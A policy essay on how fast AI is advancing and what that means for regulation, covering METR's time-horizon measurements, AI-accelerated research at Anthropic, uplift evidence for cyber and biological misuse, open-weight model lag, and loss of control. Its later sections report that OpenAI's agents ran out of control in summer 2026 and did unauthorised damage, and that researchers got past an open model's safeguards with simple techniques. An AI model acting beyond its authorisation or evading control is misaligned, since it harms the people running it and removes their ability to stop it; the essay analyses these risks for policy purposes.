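The most widely quoted measure of how fast AI is improving comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR estimates how long a skilled person needs for each of a large set of tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, in most cases by paying people to do them. It then has a model attempt each task six times and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the model's "time horizon" as the human time at which the predicted chance of success is 50%. The horizon measures task difficulty, and a model with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a two-hour task several times faster than a person would.

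METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a horizon of 3.5 minutes for a version of GPT-4 from early 2023 and 5 hours and 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. The horizon has doubled every 196 days on average since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. The most recent trend is the fastest, but it is based on the fewest models.

The test has struggled to keep up with the models. Only 31 of its 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable. METR's latest evidence, published on 20 November, includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that these capabilities are also becoming harder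 to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying a report by MIT Technology Review, puts the doubling time in METR's plot at four months and says some capabilities are still growing exponentially.

The models did much worse on work that calls for judgment. In one of the new tasks, the models designed evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. In another, they scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Companies train models for coding and mathematics partly by having a computer check the answers, which is much harder for a question like which line of research to pursue next.

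Statisticians have also questioned whether every doubling represents the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the apparent acceleration after 2023 may therefore come from models moving through this easier range. That is unlikely to explain all of it, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet already had a horizon of an hour in February 2025, and the horizon doubled about every four months between that model and Opus 4.5 nine months later.

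The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for errors in the human task times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves could be too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

They could be further off than that as a guide to real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons inferred from benchmarks with data that OpenAI and Google have published about work inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. If both horizons doubled every four months, a factor of 33 would delay powerful AI by about 20 months, which would not make it remote. But OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much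 more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. A few months is a short time to measure a trend, but if the slower growth continues, the usual extrapolations are wrong about how fast horizons are growing as well as how long they are now.

### Faster research at Anthropic

Until recently, outsiders could judge the pace of AI research only from the models that companies released. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on eleven weeks of work inside the company. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people interviewed around 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, compute, staffing and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was quite unsure of this figure and would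 not have been surprised if the true one were 1.3 times or 3 times.

The main published measurement is an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its rivals tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

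Released models alone could also suggest a single jump, when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, followed by progress at the old rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that this was a valid reading but thinks the scores of unreleased models rule it out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate fits the data quite well, so even this more sceptical reading includes a substantial acceleration.

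METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But AI could not yet contribute very significantly on its own to the most important parts of training a model.

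Readers have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR disclosed the redactions, and also that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic during the period.

On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated research in its own safety policy. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, the threshold requires that a year bring as much progress as two years would have brought without much help from AI, that automation plausibly account for a substantial part of the gain, and that further acceleration seem likely. The policy lets Anthropic base its finding on either an observed doubling or an expected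 one. Anthropic relied on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. The day before the filing, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this.

The statement is therefore mainly a forecast, and Anthropic has not published the forecasts behind it. A company selling shares has some reason to appear to be advancing quickly, but it also risks lawsuits if it misleads investors. METR's findings, which don't depend on Anthropic's motives, make the statement believable.

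### Recursive self-improvement

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a doubling implies a far larger effect on the researchers themselves. The doubling itself may sound modest for a process that some people think could end in superintelligence. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

Models improve because companies use more compute and researchers find better algorithms. Suppose compute contributes growth at rate *c* and algorithms at rate *a*, for a total rate of *c* + *a*. If the total rate doubles while *c* stays the same, algorithms have to contribute 2(*c* + *a*) − *c*, which is 2*a* + *c*. If the two had been contributing equally, algorithmic progress would have to triple. Cotra allows for uncertainty and uses a range of two to three times.

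Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. In a simple economic model where labour *L* and experimental compute *E* matter equally, the rate of discovery is proportional to √(*L* × *E*). With *E* fixed, doubling that rate takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times. The easiest discoveries also come first, so sustaining a faster pace requires more and more help. Cotra very roughly estimates that AI makes Anthropic's researchers ten times as productive. The company's staff have informally put it at about twelve times.

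Other evidence suggests a smaller effect. Anthropic's employees merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) inferred from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, assuming a line of code was worth as much as before. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree.

Recursive self-improvement would speed up AI progress further, but the acceleration would not necessarily last. Progress would keep accelerating as long as AI's help with research grew faster than new ideas became harder to find, and would slow again if the difficulty grew faster. Compute also limits progress, since a laboratory with ten times as many ideas and the same number of chips can't test them all.

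Cotra calculates that a naive extrapolation of the present acceleration would give superintelligence within a year if nothing gets in the way. One obstacle might be the judgment a researcher needs to choose a direction, which was where the models were weakest in METR's November tests. There is good evidence that AI greatly speeds up AI research, but much less evidence that it could soon do that research without human researchers.

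### The record of forecasters

Forecasters have mostly underestimated how fast AI is advancing. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) scored 18 months of predictions. The general public and superforecasters, who have unusually good records in forecasting tournaments, underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but also underestimated it. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count the figure was $100 billion by July. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of the year, but they reached 94% by September.

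Specialists who study research automation also underestimated how much AI would speed up progress. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed it up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

Most forecasts of AI progress have been too cautious, so it is sensible to expect faster progress than they predict, though how much faster is less clear. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic in Todd's scoring, so anyone who simply believed the boldest predictions would also have been wrong. The forecasts scored so far also concern measures such as revenue and test scores, which companies work hard to raise. Nobody has yet been able to score a forecast of when AI will match top experts at most cognitive work. The first premise is only that such AI *may* arrive within a few years, and the evidence of 2026 supports that. A legislator who treated it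 as a remote possibility would now have to explain why research has accelerated and why cautious forecasts keep failing.

### Slower change in the economy

AI's advance is much less visible in the economy. Output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier (US Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, November 2026). That is at the low end of the range for the past two years.

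Kapoor and Narayanan's original essay predicts this sort of result. They call the obstacles to adoption "speed limits". In medicine and other fields where an error can kill, people adopt new tools cautiously. Factory owners took nearly 40 years to get much out of electricity, because they first had to redesign their factories around it. Some products can improve only through real-world use. Developers of self-driving cars had to expand gradually, since they needed data from the road and could not risk many accidents while collecting it.

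The AI Futures Project replies that the laboratories' own use of AI matters more than a hospital's. This has held up well at Anthropic, where the usual obstacles did not stop the company from using its models for research almost as soon as it had them. But the reply does not show that the rest of the economy will adopt AI quickly, and so far it hasn't. Kapoor and Narayanan could add that research can also go only so fast if progress comes to depend on slow physical experiments.

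The productivity figure may also be a late indicator. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of frontier AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in the first part of 2026. But revenue of $100 billion is only about a third of 1% of a US economy of more than $30 trillion, and many of the customers are abroad, so it would barely show up in national statistics. Another year of eightfold growth would make the effect much easier to see.

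Slow adoption gives governments time to regulate AI in banks, schools and courts, where they can watch problems develop and respond. It helps much less with automated research or malicious use.

### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

Technology tends to change faster than the law that governs it, which legal scholars call the "pacing problem." Legislators have to learn about a technology and agree on what to do, and then an agency has to hire staff and write detailed rules. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 without any rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared 19 months later, while legislators were still negotiating, and they had to add such rules to the text. Those rules began to apply in August 2025, more than four years after the proposal.

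Legislating earlier has its own problem, the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, it is easy to change, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Amodei faced the first half of this dilemma in 2025, when he asked only for transparency, partly because he could not tell what a stricter law should require.

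Collingridge advised favouring decisions that are easy to correct and keeping a technology flexible while people learn about it. On that view, a strict rule that a legislature can repeal may be a smaller commitment than an unregulated industry that everyone comes to depend on. Dean Ball objects that agencies and licences become entrenched too.

The dilemma is slightly different for AI than for cars or plastics. A technology usually becomes hard to change because it has spread, and AI has spread much more slowly than it has improved. Researchers can also test a model for dangerous abilities before anyone uses it to do harm. So there may be a period in which governments know enough to act and AI is still easy to change. That period would end early if, for example, someone published a dangerous model's weights or an AI system escaped human control, however quickly the economy adopts AI.

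### What a delay of 18 months means

If a measure of AI capability doubles every *d* months and a law takes *T* months to have any effect, the measure will grow by a factor of 2^(*T*/*d*) in the meantime.

A realistic value for *T* is 18 months, the time before most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect. With a doubling time of 12 months, that is 1.5 doublings, or growth by a factor of about 3 (2^1.5). The last column of the table adds six months for Congress to pass the bill, which would be quick.

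| Doubling time | Growth in 18 months | Growth in 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | about 3 times | 4 times |
| 7 months (METR's original long-run estimate) | about 6 times | about 11 times |
| 4 months (close to METR's trend since 2023) | about 23 times | 64 times |

If the length of tasks that AI models can do doubled every 12 months, the models that the law eventually governed would resemble those its drafters had in mind, but they would not if it doubled every four months. At the faster rate, if a frontier model could do tasks that take a person a day when the President signed the act, its successors could do tasks that take about a month of working days by the time most of the act took effect. The same problem affects the FRONTIER Act's review of its compute threshold, which happens every two years.

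The calculation leaves out several factors, some of which would raise the result and others lower it. For example, it treats the doubling time as constant. If capability doubled every four months for nine months, and then every two months for the next nine because AI had sped up research, it would grow about 108-fold instead of about 23-fold.

However, the doubling is in the length of test tasks a model can do, and a model that can do tasks 23 times as long is not 23 times as dangerous. Danger probably rises in steps, as models gain particular abilities. The formula cannot predict whether eighteen months will include several such steps or none. Naam's comparison also suggests that useful ability inside companies may be growing more slowly than any benchmark implies.

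A law can also change behaviour before it takes effect. Companies that expect an inspection in 18 months have a reason to prepare for it, and may have to show the inspectors a model they are training today. Some rules also stay relevant longer than others. A duty to prevent mass casualties still makes sense after changes in models have made a list of required tests out of date.

The most important omission is the SAFE AI Act's emergency orders, for which *T* would be close to zero once the act is law. During the first year and a half, officials could stop a model they found dangerous, but they would have to act without most of the standards and evaluators the act is meant to provide. A shorter delay for the act's other provisions would not necessarily be better, because an agency that started in three months might have nobody able to judge a model.

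### How quickly governments can act

Governments can act quickly when officials already have the legal power they need. The United States grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, three days after its second fatal crash. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT in March 2023, four months after its launch, under a privacy law that predated ChatGPT. Congress can also pass new laws quickly. In March 2020 it approved more than $2 trillion in pandemic relief within two weeks of the declaration of a national emergency.

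Such cases refute the third premise as a general claim, since a government that begins with moderate rules can sometimes tighten them within days. But each time, the harm, or at least the alleged breach of the law, had already happened. An aviation regulator can learn from a crash and prevent the next one, but a government that waited for a catastrophe before restricting AI would have to hope that the first one was survivable and left the technology under human control.

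A narrower version of the premise is much easier to defend. If models keep improving at anything like the recent rate, a legislature that has not already created a power to restrict them will probably not create one in time by ordinary means. This supports putting the power into law early, but it does not show that officials should use it immediately. Rules that tighten only when danger appears are designed to put the power in place without using it before then.

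Any such power depends on somebody noticing the danger, and the moderate rules can help with that. Anthropic acknowledged in its filing that it had previously failed to identify an acceleration until after it had happened. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had crossed its warning threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. On 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. If the models had in fact crossed it by 15 July, the company with the best data took nearly four months, about one doubling time, to recognise the change. The public would have had less information without METR's investigation, which Anthropic agreed to voluntarily and partly censored. Congress already has the power to subpoena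 the full report, and Mowshowitz has urged it to do so.

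## Dangerous capabilities in malicious hands, and AI beyond control

The second premise is that the AI produced by fast progress could do severe harm that is hard to reverse. Fast progress calls for strict rules only if this is true. People who accept the premise usually have two dangers in mind. One is that malicious people might use a model to break into a power company's computers or make a biological weapon. The other is that an AI system might act against the people who run it. The economic statistics that make AI progress look slow provide little evidence about either danger.

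### Why misuse can come before economic change

A hospital that wants to use a new model has to check it for errors, connect it to patient records, train its staff and satisfy its lawyers. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that a criminal can skip all of this.

Attackers can also tolerate failure. A model that recommends the wrong dose for one patient in ten is useless to a hospital, but a model that breaks into one network in ten is very useful to a thief, who can try a hundred networks. Attempts are cheap, too. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, built a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to attack from start to finish. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, puts the cost of one attempt at about $85 with either of two Anthropic models, and at about $46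 and $1.19 with two Chinese open-weight models, though the cheapest model didn't get as far.

Some crimes still depend on slow steps. Ransomware gangs need a way to collect and launder the ransom, and a biological attack needs a laboratory. Misuse is likely to outpace AI's economic effects most where an attacker can do all the damage through a computer.

### Claude Mythos Preview and its restricted release

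In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the model that persuaded Amodei to ask for mandatory testing. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) calls it the first AI model that could build sophisticated exploits on its own from start to finish. An exploit is code that uses a software flaw to do something the owner never allowed, such as reading private files. Few people can write a good one, which used to protect everyone else.

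Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, so outside tests matter. AISI, which has measured the cyber abilities of frontier models since 2023, found that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps it had seen. But the simulated networks it used at the time had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm. A model that does well in such a test might still fail against a bank, but it would have a better chance against the schools, hospitals and small government agencies that Kapoor and Narayanan themselves describe as under-defended.

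Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to trusted defenders through Project Glasswing rather than putting it on general sale. The defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. This was a few months of nonproliferation to build resilience. The value of that head start depends on how many flaws people fixed before attackers had a similar tool, which they had within five months, according to Fasano and colleagues.

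### From one laboratory to anyone with the hardware

A new capability usually starts in one laboratory. Rival laboratories match it, companies sell access to it, and eventually someone publishes a model with it that anyone can download. GPT-5.5 made a similar jump in the same month as Mythos Preview, so the first rival caught up almost immediately. The open-weight model Fasano and colleagues had in mind was GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Zhipu AI released in August.

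A developer that sells access to its model can watch for misuse, ban customers, improve the safeguards and withdraw the model. AISI points out that publishing the weights gives up these options permanently. The remaining protection is mostly the model's training to refuse harmful requests, which people who have the weights can often undo easily. They may not need to with GLM-5.3, because Fasano and colleagues got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests using simple techniques that failed against Anthropic's own models. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and has an interest in this comparison, but the result is consistent with US government tests of an earlier Zhipu model, GLM-5.2. CAISI reported that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed help with developing exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of the American models it used for comparison.

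Researchers measure the lag of open-weight models by finding the closed model that an open one matches and comparing their release dates. *Open-weight models*, a running collection from the research group Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, includes estimates of the lag in general ability and in hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives Epoch's October figure for GLM-5.3. The newest evidence, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026), finds that a model whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in November performs about as well on three new simulated networks as the best closed model of June.

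| Estimate | Open-weight models | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, during 2025 | Leading models of January to September 2025 | Cyber | 6–10 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Leading models since January 2026 | Overall | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Cyber | 4–7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6–7 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Cyber | about 5 months, by release dates |

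AISI concludes that the gap has "broadly held" since July. But when the frontier is moving quickly, a gap of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. In July, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that the predecessor of Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 32.2% in government tests of hacking, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models. If the length of tasks that models can do doubles every four months, a model that is five months behind can do tasks only about 40% as long. A restricted release can therefore keep a large advantage out of attackers' hands, but only briefly.

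Developers of open models can try to remove a dangerous ability before release. Moonshot says it deliberately reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). AISI still found the model level with Mythos 5, so the reduction did not take it out of the dangerous range, though the model might have scored higher without the reduction.

### Whether AI helps novices with biological weapons

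These measurements cover hacking, and AISI warns against using them to draw conclusions about other abilities. In biology, the most useful evidence comes from trials that compare people who can use an AI model with people who can use only the internet. Researchers call the difference "uplift".

Models answer difficult biology questions well. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a researcher behind the largest laboratory trial, in a note published by METR (2026). Beginners can draw on much of this ability when the work is done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) recruited 57 novices. Ten with no science background took written and multiple-choice tests, and 47 who knew some science and programming did longer tasks on a computer. Novices with models were 4.16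 times as accurate as those with only the internet, according to a later review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). This is a large effect, but a novice who copies a model's answer gets the model's score, so the trial partly measured the models' own ability.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) tested whether AI helps novices with laboratory work. It randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology questions. For eight weeks, in up to 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked alone on harmless tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had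 used AI.

Four of the 77 people with access to AI models (5.2%) completed the central sequence of tasks, as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). This difference is far too small to be meaningful. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. It also got further through the intermediate steps. Both groups found YouTube more useful than any single model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone.

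The trial was too small to show that models do not help. The organisers had expected about 19% of the internet group to finish, but so few people in either group did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues later pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI most likely gave a modest benefit, though it may have given none. A fivefold benefit is very unlikely, at least for these people and these models.

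The trial may overstate the danger, since its participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the steps into one project. It may also understate the danger, since participants had only four hours of training in using the models, which are now more than a year old. Open-weight models trail the leading models by around four months overall, so the help these volunteers had is probably now available to anyone, with no classifier to remove. Experts from neighbouring fields may be more worrying than novices, because they already know how to work in a laboratory. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that they could use AI to fill the gaps in what they know.

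Other trials are smaller, and their results are mixed. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists two from 2024, with 15 teams and 30 experts, that found no significant uplift, and a later one in which Claude Opus 4 raised scores by a factor of about 2.5. In November 2026 the developer Reflection compared its new model, Beam, with an open-weight model that anyone could already download. Beam's users scored lower than the other model's users on plans for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus in a laboratory, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), though the sample was too small for statistical significance. The choice of comparison matters more than the result, because a model that might look dangerous compared with the internet may add nothing to the models already in circulation. If every developer compares its new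 model only with existing ones, each release can look harmless even as the overall danger rises.

Uplift in a laboratory test would not translate directly into attacks. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a hypothetical fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the trial with a doubling of the chance of a human-caused outbreak. By this standard, mid-2025 models raised the risk by far less than a doubling. No trial of comparable size has yet tested late-2026 models.

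### Attack and defence in software and in biology

The same capability can be much more dangerous in one field than another, depending on the offence-defence balance. In software, defenders have several advantages. They can run a new model on their own code before they publish it, they can see source code that attackers may have to guess at, and they can send a repair for a flaw to millions of machines at once.

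Those advantages depend on speed. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that the makers of a popular web browser had published but not yet delivered to users. The model worked out what the fixes were for and built attacks on all six versions of the browser they tried, for about $1,000 each. It took less than two days. Similar attempts against another browser failed. The researchers also reported a previously unknown flaw to the first browser's makers, who fixed it. They make no claim about whether AI helps attackers or defenders more overall, but their experiment shows that weekly updates, which used to be fast, may now be too slow.

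In a footnote to his June essay, Amodei suggested that the worst biological dangers could be much harder to handle than hacking, because attackers in biology have "a strong advantage" over defenders and a catastrophe could be far worse. He did not explain the advantage there, but the main reason is that people cannot be protected overnight the way software can be patched. In 2020 scientists designed a Covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence, but it took about eleven months to test it and begin giving it to the public. A virus also copies itself, so an attacker would not need to reach each victim.

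Attackers gain this advantage only once they have a working weapon. Until then, biology is harder for them than hacking, as the low completion rates in the laboratory trial suggest. Someone who downloads a capable model can try to break into a computer the same evening, whereas a would-be bioterrorist still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. The difficulty of making a weapon has been the main protection against biological attack. Better vaccines and monitoring also help, but they would have to do much more than they do now if AI removed much of that difficulty.

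### "Easy nukes" and the number of people with access

The philosopher Nick Bostrom considered an extreme version of this problem in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium or plutonium, which are so hard to make that only a few governments have managed it. Bostrom pointed out that this difficulty is a lucky fact about physics, which nobody knew in advance. He asked what would have happened if nuclear energy had been easy to release, for example by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Millions of people could then each have destroyed a city from home.

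Bostrom calls this thought experiment "easy nukes". In a large population, a few people will always want to kill as many others as they can, for ideological or personal reasons or for no reason others can understand. Normally they lack the means, but easy nukes would provide them, even if people became no worse. Deterrence would fail against those willing to die, and punishment would come only after a city had been destroyed.

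Bostrom's general hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world becomes far better at preventive policing and global cooperation. He did not claim to have proved it. One possible example he gave was do-it-yourself biology, if it someday allowed anyone with basic training to kill millions.

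To control ordinary nuclear weapons, a government watches a few states and a rare material, but with easy nukes, the number of people who have the capability matters more than the intentions of any one of them. Suppose each person with access to a dangerous capability has a probability *p* of carrying out a successful catastrophic attack in a given year, and *N* people have access. The expected number of attacks is *N* × *p*. If people act independently, the chance of at least one attack is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. The table uses an invented *p* of one in ten million.

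| People with access | Expected attacks per year | Chance of at least one in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0001 | 0.01% |
| 1 million | 0.1 | about 10% |
| 10 million | 1 | 63% |
| 100 million | 10 | more than 99.99% |

The chance of an attack in a given year is negligible with a thousand users, even if nobody checks who they are, but close to certain with a hundred million, even if almost all of them are harmless. If better policing halved *p*, each user's chance of carrying out an attack in a year, a hundred million users would still carry out five attacks a year on average. To bring the yearly chance of any attack below 10%, the authorities would have to make each user about a hundred times less likely to succeed.

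The danger depends on how much harm one attack can do. Companies and governments already live with many serious hacks, and ten more a year would be expensive, but ten engineered pandemics a year would be unbearable, and even one might be. Access therefore matters much more for biology than for most hacking, even though there is stronger evidence that AI already gives attackers new abilities in hacking.

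A count of downloads also exaggerates the present danger from biology, because *N* in the calculation should include only people who could carry out the attack with the model's help. Most people who download a model could not do the laboratory work, and the trials of 2025 suggest that AI had not yet enlarged the group who could by much. If a later model could coach ordinary people through the practical steps, or operate laboratory equipment for them, *N* might rise from thousands to millions even if no one's intentions changed.

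### Resilience or nonproliferation

Kapoor and Narayanan do not think current AI is anything like easy nukes. They argue that society has already absorbed tools that find software flaws far better than people do. Fuzzers, for example, feed a program huge numbers of unusual inputs and record which ones make it crash. They have been "superhuman" for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders had them too, often with better access to the software they were testing, so fuzzers became part of ordinary security work and governments did not need to restrict them.

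For biology, they propose defences that do not depend on controlling AI. Companies that make synthetic DNA can check orders for dangerous sequences, and governments can track hazardous materials. Trusted experts can try to misuse AI and report the gaps they find. These measures would also work against someone who used no AI.

Their main objection to nonproliferation is that it depends on a single chokepoint. In the essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they warn that one breakthrough that made models much cheaper to train could defeat it. A country that had relied on restrictions and neglected its defences would then be worse off than one that had prepared. Resilience spreads protection over many barriers, so an attacker who gets past one still faces the rest.

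Several independent barriers can greatly reduce the risk of a catastrophe, but a capable model might help an attacker get past all of them. Suppose that ten million people have access and that, on average, one of them each year makes an attempt that would succeed without any barriers. The chance of a catastrophe in a given year would then be 63%. Three independent barriers that each stop 70% of attempts would let only 2.7% through and lower that chance to about 3%. If the model's help meant that each barrier stopped only 40% of attempts, the chance would rise to about 19%. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* provides some evidence for this worry, reporting that AI agents did better than the median expert in tests that included evading the screening of DNA orders, so screening needs to improve as models do.

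The comparison with fuzzers is also weaker than it was. A fuzzer finds a crash, and a skilled person then has to turn it into an attack. The browser experiment suggests that an open-weight model can now do much of that work, by abandoning approaches that fail and combining several flaws. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the earlier transition went badly for a while, recalling that 15-year-olds brought down some of the largest websites. They expect another rough period with AI, and call efforts such as Project Glasswing important but insufficient.

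Some attacks may move faster than the defence. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a dispute about this between Clem Delangue, who runs the model-sharing company Hugging Face, and a critic of open release. Delangue thinks a system that stops one attack can stop millions. The critic replies that a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, while a hospital can't. Both can be right, because Hugging Face has excellent engineers and can deploy a new defence the same day, but a hospital with old equipment may not have anyone whose job is to install updates.

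Nonproliferation and resilience are less opposed than their supporters sometimes suggest. Restricting a model's release gives defenders time, and building resilience is the best use of that time. Kapoor and Narayanan can accept testing before release, and supporters of restrictions generally want better DNA screening too. The two sides disagree about what should happen after four to seven months, when an open-weight model catches up. If defenders can be ready by then, restrictions can be temporary, and fairly mild rules might suffice. If defenders need years, as they might to develop new vaccines or secure the computers in small hospitals, a short delay achieves little, and a government would also have to restrict open-weight models, which is much harder to enforce.

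Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge a weakness in their approach: resilience needs money from legislatures and cooperation between many agencies and companies, and they call the US government's record on this "underwhelming". The evidence favours resilience against most cyberattacks, because the defences exist and work when people use them. It also supports resilience in biology, but gives much less reason to think that resilience alone would be enough against a model that could guide a beginner through the whole process. Nobody has shown that such a model exists. If one appeared, the argument for keeping it out of most people's hands would be very strong.

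### When the AI is the adversary

In all these cases a person decides to do harm. Loss of control means that an AI system does something its developers and users do not want, and they cannot stop it. It might pursue a goal that training gave it by accident, or take an assigned goal much too far. This requires neither malicious intent nor wide access. A company could lose control of a model before releasing it, in which case restricting the release would not help.

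People have different motives, so it is reasonable to treat their decisions as roughly independent. But ten thousand copies of one AI model share the same weights, so if one copy would attack a computer network in a certain situation, most of the others probably would too. The risk would come less from a few rare individuals than from a flaw common to all the copies, which might go unnoticed until a situation triggered it.

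Until 2026 the evidence that AI could escape human control came mostly from theory and laboratory tests. In June Amodei expected biological risks to follow the cyber risks of Mythos Preview soon, with serious risks from autonomous AI perhaps "not far behind". OpenAI's agents ran out of control that summer, so the public had a clear warning about autonomous AI before it had one about biological risks. Hugging Face, which was attacked in what The Next Web calls "OpenAI's breach", used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. This is a point in favour of open models, because a company under attack can run them on its own computers without anyone's permission.

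The summer's events show that present agents can do unauthorised damage, but not that an AI system can survive a determined effort to shut it down, which would make loss of control hard to reverse. Kapoor and Narayanan could reasonably regard the events as ordinary security failures that call for better monitoring and tighter permissions. Such measures would help, because a well-defended network is hard for both criminals and runaway agents to break into.

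How reassuring this is depends on how quickly the next incidents become more serious. The AI Futures Project expects continuous but very steep progress rather than a sudden jump to superintelligence. On that view there will be warnings, and the events of summer 2026 may have been one, but each warning could leave less time to respond than the one before. Rules that require testing only before a model's public release would miss part of this danger, because a company can use the model internally for months before then, with access to the company's code and computers.

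## What radical measures would do, and whether they could be enforced

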